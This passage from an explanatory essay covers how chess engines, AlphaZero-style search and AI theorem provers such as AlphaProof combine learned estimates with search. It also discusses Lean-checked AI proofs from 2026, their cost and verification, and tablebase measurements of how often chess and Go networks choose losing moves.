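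When a knight moves from g1 to f3, only two of the network's inputs change. The program subtracts the weights for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3, which takes 2,000 operations. A capture changes one more input. The remaining layers are small, so the program can evaluate the new position quickly. Like alpha-beta pruning, this shortcut is exact, because it gives the same sums as recalculating from scratch. It works well in a search because each position differs from the previous one by a single move.

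Stockfish, a free program generally considered the strongest chess engine, adopted NNUE in 2020. In version 16.1, its developers removed the hand-written evaluation and added a second, smaller network to save time on easy positions. They have since removed the smaller network too. According to the announcement for version 19, the current release, this improved play in positions where that network had done badly.

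The announcement reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which, according to Stockfish, had gained up to 46 points over version 17. The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and a 44-point lead corresponds to about 56 per cent.

Stockfish's developers still choose some of the network's inputs. Version 18 introduced inputs that represent threats, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs that represent pairs of pawns. The pawn inputs resemble Shannon's terms for pawn structure, but training now sets their weights. The scores used in that training are also approximations, because the developers had a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival program, rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

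### How AlphaZero searches and learns

Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero's single neural network has a policy output and a value output, and so serves as both a policy network and a value network. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. These outputs guide a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of positions by repeating three steps:

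1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, using a formula to choose each one, until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated.
2. The network evaluates this position once, giving a value and a probability for each possible next move.
3. The program goes back along the path. For each move on it, the program adds one to the number of visits and includes the new value in the move's average, reversing the sign whenever the turn passes to the other player.

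In position *s*, the formula selects the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* P(*s*, *a*) √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*)).

Q(*s*, *a*) is the average value found so far after move *a*, P(*s*, *a*) is the move's probability from the policy output, and N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried the move. N(*s*) is the total number of visits to all moves, and *c* is a constant that determines how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. The following example has three moves and 100 visits so far, with *c* = 1.

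| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The policy rated A higher, but B has led to better positions, so the program tries B next. If the total reached 10,000 visits while C still had only five, C's bonus would be 1.67, enough to make the program try C again. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

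The name "Monte Carlo" comes from earlier programs, which evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Plaat recalls that this method upset researchers who had grown up with minimax search, because it deliberately missed moves. They had learned to check every move, since one that looks harmless can hide a deep attack. Yet after the method was introduced in 2006, it worked much better than minimax in the board game Go. AlphaZero evaluates positions with its value output instead of random games.

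Averaging is also less sensitive than minimax search to random errors in the estimates. If 30 moves are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error of about half a pawn, the highest estimate will typically be about a whole pawn too high, and minimax picks that one. When a program averages many estimates, the errors tend to cancel. But if a single reply refutes a move, the program may need many visits before the average falls far enough to show it.

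AlphaZero begins training with random parameters and plays against itself, using the search to choose its moves. For each position it records π, the share of visits that each move received, and *z*, the final result for the player to move. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

ℓ = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *k*‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>,

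where *v* is the predicted result and *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability that the policy output assigned to move *a*. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the policy output matches the visits. If the policy gave a move 30 per cent and the search gave it 70 per cent of the visits, training raises the move's probability. The last term, with a small constant *k*, discourages large parameters. Leela's networks have the same two targets, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains.

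This loop improves the network because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy output alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the next search uses the improved network. At first the estimates are useless, and the only reliable information comes from games that end and from checkmates the search happens to find. As the network learns to recognise positions close to the end, searches that reach those positions return better estimates, and the network gradually learns to evaluate earlier positions too. Retrograde analysis also works backwards from the end of the game, but it computes exact values, whereas this loop can pass errors back to earlier positions.

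The program still needs the rules throughout to determine which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won. (A later program, MuZero, learned its own substitute for some of this information.) DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* gives AlphaZero's training time for chess as about nine hours.

### Many quick estimates or fewer slow ones

AlphaZero's network was far larger and far slower than anything Stockfish could have used at the time. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million or so.

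Searching 875 times as many positions in the same time adds only about four half-moves of depth, because with 35 moves per position and perfectly ordered pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9. A slow evaluation function can make up for this if its estimates are as good as those a fast one gives after searching four half-moves further. This comparison is rough, because both programs also skip moves that merely look unpromising, and they run on different kinds of hardware.

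Since Stockfish adopted neural networks, the faster approach has regained the lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. With that gap, Stockfish should score about 77 per cent against Leela. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

Leela has also won some tournaments against Stockfish. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network design that added more than 100 points to Leela's strength at each of three time limits. With it, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-program knockout event and won two larger tournaments. So the evidence doesn't establish whether quick or slow estimates are better in general. Stockfish's fast network also learned from positions scored by a Leela network, so Stockfish's advantage depends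 partly on slow estimates.

### Playing without search

If better estimates can replace some search, a good enough network might replace all of it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could do this. They took 10 million games people played on Lichess in February 2023 and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

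They converted each score into a chance of winning. On their scale, a one-pawn advantage corresponds to about 59 per cent and a nine-pawn advantage to about 96 per cent. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges each move's chance of winning fell into. To play, it evaluates every legal move separately and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance, without examining the opponent's replies.

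Memorising games can't explain how well this worked. The network solved 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in the training data. In fast games on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the gap: people resign in lost positions, while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

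The network's estimates left out how long a win would take, because the training data scored every forced checkmate as 100 per cent, regardless of its length. In a winning position, several moves could therefore look equally good, and the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another without finishing any of them. In one game a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves, but chose a move that forced it in five. This did no harm in itself, but a program that keeps postponing the win has more chances to make a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 per cent, so in its games on Lichess the network had some help from search when it was clearly winning.

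The network also had no record of earlier positions, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a check for this, but the network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search, in a tournament between programs. The transformer's rating was 2299, on a scale that applies only within that tournament.

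| Program | Policy output only | Value output only | With 400 rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

This modest amount of search added about 440 to 690 points. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, the setting used to produce the training scores, reached 2711. The transformer had learned much of what Stockfish finds by searching, but it was still about 400 points weaker.

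Later networks have narrowed the gap. Monroe and colleagues argued that the 2024 design was poorly suited to the chessboard because it arranged the squares in a line, like the words of a sentence. This put opposite corners as far apart as possible, although a bishop can travel between them in one move. Their network has 191 million parameters and adjusts the connections between squares according to the position on the board. They trained it to predict the choices Leela's search made in games against itself.

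In a tournament on the same rating scale, with the 2024 transformer again at 2299, the new network reached 2374 with a single evaluation per move, using about one fifty-sixth as much arithmetic as the older network. It reached 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. Anyone can try this style of play with Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0*, from August 2025, which includes modes that use only the policy or value output. By December 2025, players on the TalkChess forum were using version 0.32.1 and a newer series of networks. Ham, a correspondence grandmaster, asked there whether there was compelling evidence that the newer networks were better for careful analysis as well as for fast games.

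Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from the network that had reached 2374 and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. They reasoned that a policy trained to imitate a search may not be the best for playing without one. Their best version gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and scored 52 per cent in 1,000 games against the original. The gain was small, and the researchers acknowledge that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates it.

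Miłosz and colleagues also avoid calling these networks grandmasters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does use that label for the same starting network, and reports that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. But a grandmaster title normally requires a rating of 2500 in long games, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that nobody has tested any of these networks in such games. Online ratings for fast games also tend to be well above the ratings the same players earn in person.

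The lack of search matters more when a position requires a longer combination. The starting network solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles with checkmate in one move, but only 58 per cent of those with checkmate in five. In the same study, additional training on puzzles alone raised the network's accuracy on a general set from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but lowered its playing strength by about 258 points. Most positions in a real game don't contain a winning combination, as every puzzle does, so a player who looks for one in every position will often choose the wrong move.

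## Learned guidance for proof search, with exact checking

Programs that search for formal proofs use policy and value networks much as AlphaZero does. A chess program usually has to rely on its estimates, but a proof search succeeds only when it finds a complete proof, which Lean checks without using the estimates.

A proof state in Lean consists of hypotheses, which are the available assumptions, and goals, which are the statements still to be proved. A person or program changes the state by entering a tactic, a short command that carries out one step. Suppose the goal is that *m* + *n* is even, and the hypotheses are `hm`, that *m* is even, and `hn`, that *n* is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. A search might go as follows.

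| Tactic the network suggests | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `exact hm` | The hypothesis `hm` is the proof | Rejected: `hm` is about *m*, and the goal is about *m* + *n* |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Let *a* be the number with *m* = *a* + *a* | Accepted |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | Let *b* be the number with *n* = *b* + *b* | Accepted |
| `use a` | Half of *m* + *n* is *a* | Accepted: the goal becomes *m* + *n* = *a* + *a* |
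| `use a + b`, from the state before `use a` | Half of *m* + *n* is *a* + *b* | Accepted: the goal becomes *m* + *n* = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*) |
| `linarith` | The goal follows by simple arithmetic | Accepted: no goals remain |

The network made two mistakes, `exact hm` and `use a`. Lean rejected `exact hm`, so the program discarded it immediately. The tactic `use a` resembles a legal chess move that loses. Lean allows it, but the new goal is true only if *n* is zero, so a search could continue from there for hours without finishing. A good value estimate would steer the search away from that state. The finished proof contains only the other four tactics.

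Tactics can also contain errors. `linarith` is itself a small search program, and it has to produce a detailed proof that a separate part of Lean, the kernel, checks. A bug in `linarith` may make it fail on a true statement, but the kernel would still reject a faulty proof.

Bad guidance therefore slows the search without making the result wrong. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof with 50 possible steps at each stage, a program guessing at random would succeed about once in 10<sup>34</sup> attempts. If a network gives the right step a probability of 50 per cent at every stage, about one attempt in a million (2<sup>20</sup>) succeeds. At 90 per cent, about one in eight does. A prover that is wrong half the time can still make a million attempts, whereas a chess player who chose a losing move that often would lose almost every game.

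### From rules of thumb to language models

Guided proof search dates from the beginning of AI. In 1956 Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, worked backwards from a theorem to statements that would imply it, using hand-written rules of thumb to choose among them. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted, in a passage quoted by Dean and Naibo, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem, but both took decades longer.

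Resolution, which John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965, replaced such rules of thumb with a single rule that could in principle find any proof in first-order logic. But it produced too many statements. A hundred assumptions form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields a new statement, the program has about 600 statements after one round, 18,000 after two and 17 million after three, nearly all of them irrelevant. Programmers added preferences, such as combining the shortest statements first, but these only delayed the growth.

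Provers of this kind also build new statements out of ones they already have. A proof may need an expression that appears nowhere in the current state, such as the *n*<sup>2</sup> in the proof about sums of odd numbers. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, a language model for the Metamath proof system. It generated each proof step as text, so it could produce new expressions. The maintainers of Metamath's library adopted several of GPT-f's proofs, which were shorter than the existing ones.

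### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with AlphaZero's method. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads a Lean state as text and outputs several possible tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

AlphaProof uses nearly the same formula as AlphaZero to decide where to search, with a few changes to suit proofs. A chess program can list every legal move, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof samples a few from the network, discards the ones Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search keeps returning to a state, it samples more tactics there. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move. It keeps extending one tree until it finds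 a proof or reaches its search limit.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts. To prove "P and Q", for example, a program must prove both P and Q. The resulting states are like chess positions with the opponent to move, because the proof has to deal with every part, just as a winning plan has to answer every reply. AlphaProof scores such a state by its longest branch, so parts that need three and five steps count as five, not eight. This scoring favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. The search favours the unproved part that looks hardest, which makes sense because proving the easy parts doesn't help if the hard one is false.

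Training AlphaProof was harder to arrange than training a chess program. AlphaZero could begin every practice game from the same position, but no single starting point leads to all of mathematics, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting with about 2,500 expert translations. The model turned roughly a million problems into 80 million formal statements, including many versions of the same problem.

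Many of the translations were wrong. In a test before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator got 60 per cent of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on the first try, and only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem. It chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check either result.

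The network first learned to predict text from 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. After that, it learned mostly from proofs and disproofs it found itself. From each one, it learned to predict the tactics that worked and the number of steps remaining. It did not train on failed attempts. The system focused on problems it had rarely tried or solved only some of the time, and allowed more search on a problem after each failure.

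This last stage took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI processors, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days. The training reduced the search needed later. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search per problem, which earlier versions could not do even with far more rounds.

For each problem that remained unsolved, Hubert and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaProof on variants of the problem while it continued to attempt the original. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. For the problem about odd numbers, a useful variant would be the stronger claim that the sum is exactly *n*<sup>2</sup>. The variants didn't have to be true, since AlphaProof could also learn by disproving them.

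The results below are for past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and for problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The two larger budgets include the extra training.

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
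| 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, yet it only doubled the share of Putnam problems solved and less than doubled the share of Olympiad problems solved. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of extra training, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. A separate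 system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score was 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold.

The time taken makes this a poor comparison with the contestants. Almost all of the hundreds of generated answers were wrong, but exact checking kept those errors out of the final solutions.

### Writing a whole proof at once

Other systems write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is a language model that mixes explanations in ordinary language with formal proof. It can plan the whole argument in words before writing the first tactic, and the program that runs it doesn't need to save and restore thousands of Lean states.

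The disadvantage of generating a whole proof at once is that one mistake spoils the attempt. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step proof succeeds about once in three attempts, but a 200-step proof succeeds about once in 28,500. A step-by-step search can discard an illegal tactic and keep everything before it, though further search is still needed to find out which legal tactics lead nowhere.

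According to Hubert and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9 per cent of a set of high-school competition problems and 5.3 per cent of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved 96.3 and 27.9 per cent with two chip-minutes per problem. These figures can't show which design is better, because the systems used different versions of the high-school set and differed in their training and in how much computation they used.

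Developers have since combined the two approaches. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes whole proofs as a series of lemmas and uses Lean's error messages to revise them. If one lemma fails, it can keep the others that work. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that ByteDance solved four of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, and that the start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five. People still had to prepare the questions in a form the models could use.

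### What the proofs of 2026 cost

The Navier–Stokes proof came from a general-purpose model working on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down, much as AlphaProof tries to prove some statements and disprove others. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours settling a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

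Over 88 hours, about 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, or roughly the length of a hundred novels. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The agents therefore seem to have spent most of the search developing an argument in ordinary mathematical language, without an exact check on every step.

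OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. The actual cost of the unreleased model may have been quite different.

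These figures show that search can still require a lot of computation even with very strong guidance, but unguided search would have required far more. Randomly listed candidate proofs totaling 130 billion tokens would cover less than a billionth of the possibilities for the 20-step example. OpenAI's staff also helped by deciding which problems should get more agents, using a coding tool to combine the most useful ideas from different groups, and switching to a newer version of the model partway through.

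Other problems have cost far less. In August 2026 Willison reported that OpenAI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress in at least a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each. OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a fairer test, First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online, and experts graded the answers of four AI systems. At least one system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

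By November, Lean was checking results across mathematics and computer science. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Lean versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It also describes OpenAI's proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. The main claims of that proof are also in Lean.

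### Proving the right statement

An exact check depends first on the checker being correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. For the Riemann proof, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib ran several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also checked an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

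Errors more often come from the statement being proved. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*<sup>*n*</sup> + *y*<sup>*n*</sup> = *z*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean but forgets the word "positive", a program can disprove it with 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>. Lean will correctly accept the disproof, but it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem. AlphaProof's translator got 40 per cent of the sample problems wrong, which was acceptable because the problems were only for practice. Someone who wants the answer to a particular question needs that question to be translated correctly.

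People can guard against this by reading the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, but Mathlib states the hypothesis in only a few. The two organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. The proof relies directly only on Mathlib, so it adds no other library whose definitions people would have to trust.

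OpenAI proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it, which is one of the outcomes the official Navier–Stokes problem accepts as a solution. But a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version is still a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, readers cannot rely on the Lean check to verify the paper's argument.

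Sometimes the original question is unclear. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some loosely worded. When an AI system solved number 728, Tao wrote that the solution was in the spirit of the problem, as the community around a website about Erdős's problems had reconstructed it. Lean can check a proof of any one reading, but people have to decide which one Erdős meant.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the result about fluids without viscosity made it look the most promising. That is a sensible way for a company to choose a problem for testing a model, but it may not match what mathematicians most need. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that research requires new concepts, while competition problems use a fixed stock of them. They also say that giving AI a sense of which ideas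 are interesting is still an open question.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Tao argues that solving problems has worked well as a goal because it usually brought other benefits. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a method, which others then learned and applied elsewhere. Tao describes five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly accelerated the first two. The last two depend on mathematicians' time and agreement, so Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than anyone can use them. The Erdős website already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

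Better writing by AI would only partly help. Current models often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly, but Tao thinks a proof can also be too polished. In a proof written by a human, readers can see where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an awkward change of notation. If every step looks equally easy, they may follow the proof without learning much.

On 3 September 2026, Tao applied this argument to the Navier–Stokes problem. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces part of the thread, in which he warned that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He imagined a company solving it with an autonomous system and enormous amounts of computation but keeping the process private, in which case mathematics would gain almost nothing. OpenAI announced its proof five days later.

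Sunehag replied that the scale of the computation does not determine whether a proof improves people's understanding. He said a proof does so if it gives them ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. He pointed to two early papers that followed OpenAI's release. One appeared the next day and used a language model to inspect the Lean proof, then built on the theorem to prove a further result. The other explained part of the construction more accessibly.

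Sunehag is right about scale, since an enormous search could produce a one-page proof that everyone finds illuminating. His two examples are less persuasive. People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, and in the first paper a language model did some of the reading. The second example is closer to what Tao wants, but it covers only part of the argument, and the later stages that Tao values most usually take years. Tao's complaint was partly about secrecy. He thinks authors help others absorb a result by describing their false starts, and a finished proof omits them, however much computation they took.

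The length of a proof is a more direct obstacle than the effort of finding it. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Mint reports that Alpöge released it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The proof may contain a much shorter argument, but somebody would have to find it, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't show where to look.

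## How often learned evaluators are wrong, and what is known about how they work

Chess has no equivalent of Lean, so measuring how often a program chooses a wrong move requires an answer key. Tablebases provide one for positions with few pieces, whereas a stronger program would only give another estimate.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study human mistakes in chess. They counted a move as a mistake if it worsened the player's minimax value, turning a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. By this definition, taking longer than necessary to win is not a mistake, and a player in a lost position can't make one. They examined about 25 million decisions in positions with up to six pieces, and found that the difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's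 rating or the time left on the clock.

### Chess networks against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied the same definition to two Leela networks. The weak one had received only 60 training updates since starting from random play, and the strong one was the best of its series in May 2021. They tested the networks on nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces, using every position where at least one legal move would worsen the result. The totals below are for the six four-piece endings, which have about 20.6 million such positions.

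| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 rounds of search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training reduced the number of mistakes made without search by a factor of 43, and adding search reduced the remaining mistakes by a factor of 67. In positions with three pieces, the strong network made no mistakes with search.

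The remaining mistakes were concentrated in unusual positions. Only 3.4 per cent of queen-against-rook positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2 per cent of these draws but in only 0.15 per cent of the wins. It also made more mistakes in positions with an uncommon distance to checkmate. It may have seen too few unusual positions in training, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position came up in its games against itself.

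Search sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one ending, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy output rated the pawn move slightly higher (35.6 per cent to 34.8), but the value output rated the king move higher. With up to 1,600 rounds, the search followed the value output and chose the king move. With about 2,700 or more, it looked far enough ahead to confirm the win and chose the pawn move. In another position, the network and the search both initially picked a king move that only draws, and the search needed about 12,000 rounds to find a winning one.

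*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to five pieces and added Stockfish. Both programs chose moves without search in 17 kinds of ending. The test used about 18.4 million positions, including all those with three or four pieces and a 1 per cent sample of those with five.

| Positions | Stockfish mistakes | Leela mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All wins | 1.47% | 1.32% |
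| All draws | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, wins | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, draws | 7.5% | 3.55% |

If a program made mistakes in 1.3 per cent of its moves, independently of each other, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making at least one in a thirty-move attempt to win. Error rates varied widely between positions. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Stockfish erred in 9.6 per cent and Leela in 4.6 per cent. In won positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish erred in only 0.26 per cent. An overall percentage therefore depends heavily on which endings the researchers include, and Leela's lower totals don't show that its network is better in general. If wins and draws are counted separately, Stockfish made fewer mistakes in nine of the twelve sets with five pieces. The totals also include positions where no mistake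 is possible, such as a king and bishop against a lone king, which neither side can win, whereas Haque and colleagues left such positions out.

Sadmine and colleagues then let both programs search 400 positions per move in four sets where their results had differed most clearly. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed, although Leela stayed ahead.

These results are old and in one respect unfair to Stockfish. The researchers used Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29.0, the latest releases at the time. To make the programs comparable, they set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest its strength limiter offered. The limiter makes Stockfish play below full strength, so it may have caused some of the mistakes. Stockfish has since reached version 19, and the Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 20 Elo points for version 17.1 alone. Nobody seems to have published a similar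 test of the current networks, so their error rates in these endings are unknown. Both programs can look up such positions in a tablebase during a game, so the tests matter mainly as a sample of how the networks judge positions. It is also unknown how well that sample represents positions with twenty or thirty pieces.

A more recent experiment shows how much the choice of opponent can affect a measurement. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights the researchers derived by hand instead of by training. With a king and rook against a king, one network checkmated a particular search program from 61.79 per cent of positions, but could force checkmate against every possible defence from only 8.66 per cent. With a queen instead of a rook, the figures were 54.41 and 29.16 per cent. The researchers closed the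 gap by building a table of distances to checkmate into the network, which requires solving the ending first. They don't claim that all hand-written rules must do this badly, and Torres y Quevedo's 1914 machine shows that explicit rules can be enough for the rook ending.

### Go puzzles with exact answers

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than their opponent. No tablebase covers a full-sized board. But near the end of a game, groups of stones that are certain to survive can divide the board into small areas that don't affect each other. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and then work out which to play in first.

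*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared such a solver with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which extends AlphaZero's method. The hardest tests were 22 puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Without search, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58.2 per cent of them. With 100 visits, equivalent to 100 rounds of AlphaZero's search, it did so in 73.6 per cent. In 126 easier positions, many with several winning moves, the figures were 94.3 and 98.3 per cent.

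As the researchers kept doubling the search, up to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle with four winning moves, KataGo found one of them after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move with more search. In another, with a single winning move, it had still not settled on that move after more than 200,000 visits, and from 25,600 onwards nearly all visits went to a losing move. Its estimates barely differed between winning and losing moves, so searching longer mostly added more of the same wrong estimates.

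With only 22 puzzles, each counts for 4.5 percentage points, and the book's puzzles were designed to be difficult. But KataGo also lost from some easier positions. In matches against the solver from the 126 positions, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win 90.8 per cent of the time. Its mistakes included some simple endings with long corridors of similar value, where it often captured stones worth slightly less instead.

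In 125 positions where one kind of gain was clearly the largest, KataGo's strong network without search found a winning move 92.6 per cent of the time and a move with the largest gain 82.4 per cent. Much of this difference may come from a training goal that rewards winning, since a player can often gain slightly less and still win.

### Nim, where the exact rule is short

A chess or Go network might go wrong because the right answer takes too much computation. That can't be the reason in Nim, where the binary test finds a winning move almost instantly. The nim-sum records the result of the test. It has a 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in each column with an even number. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

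| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
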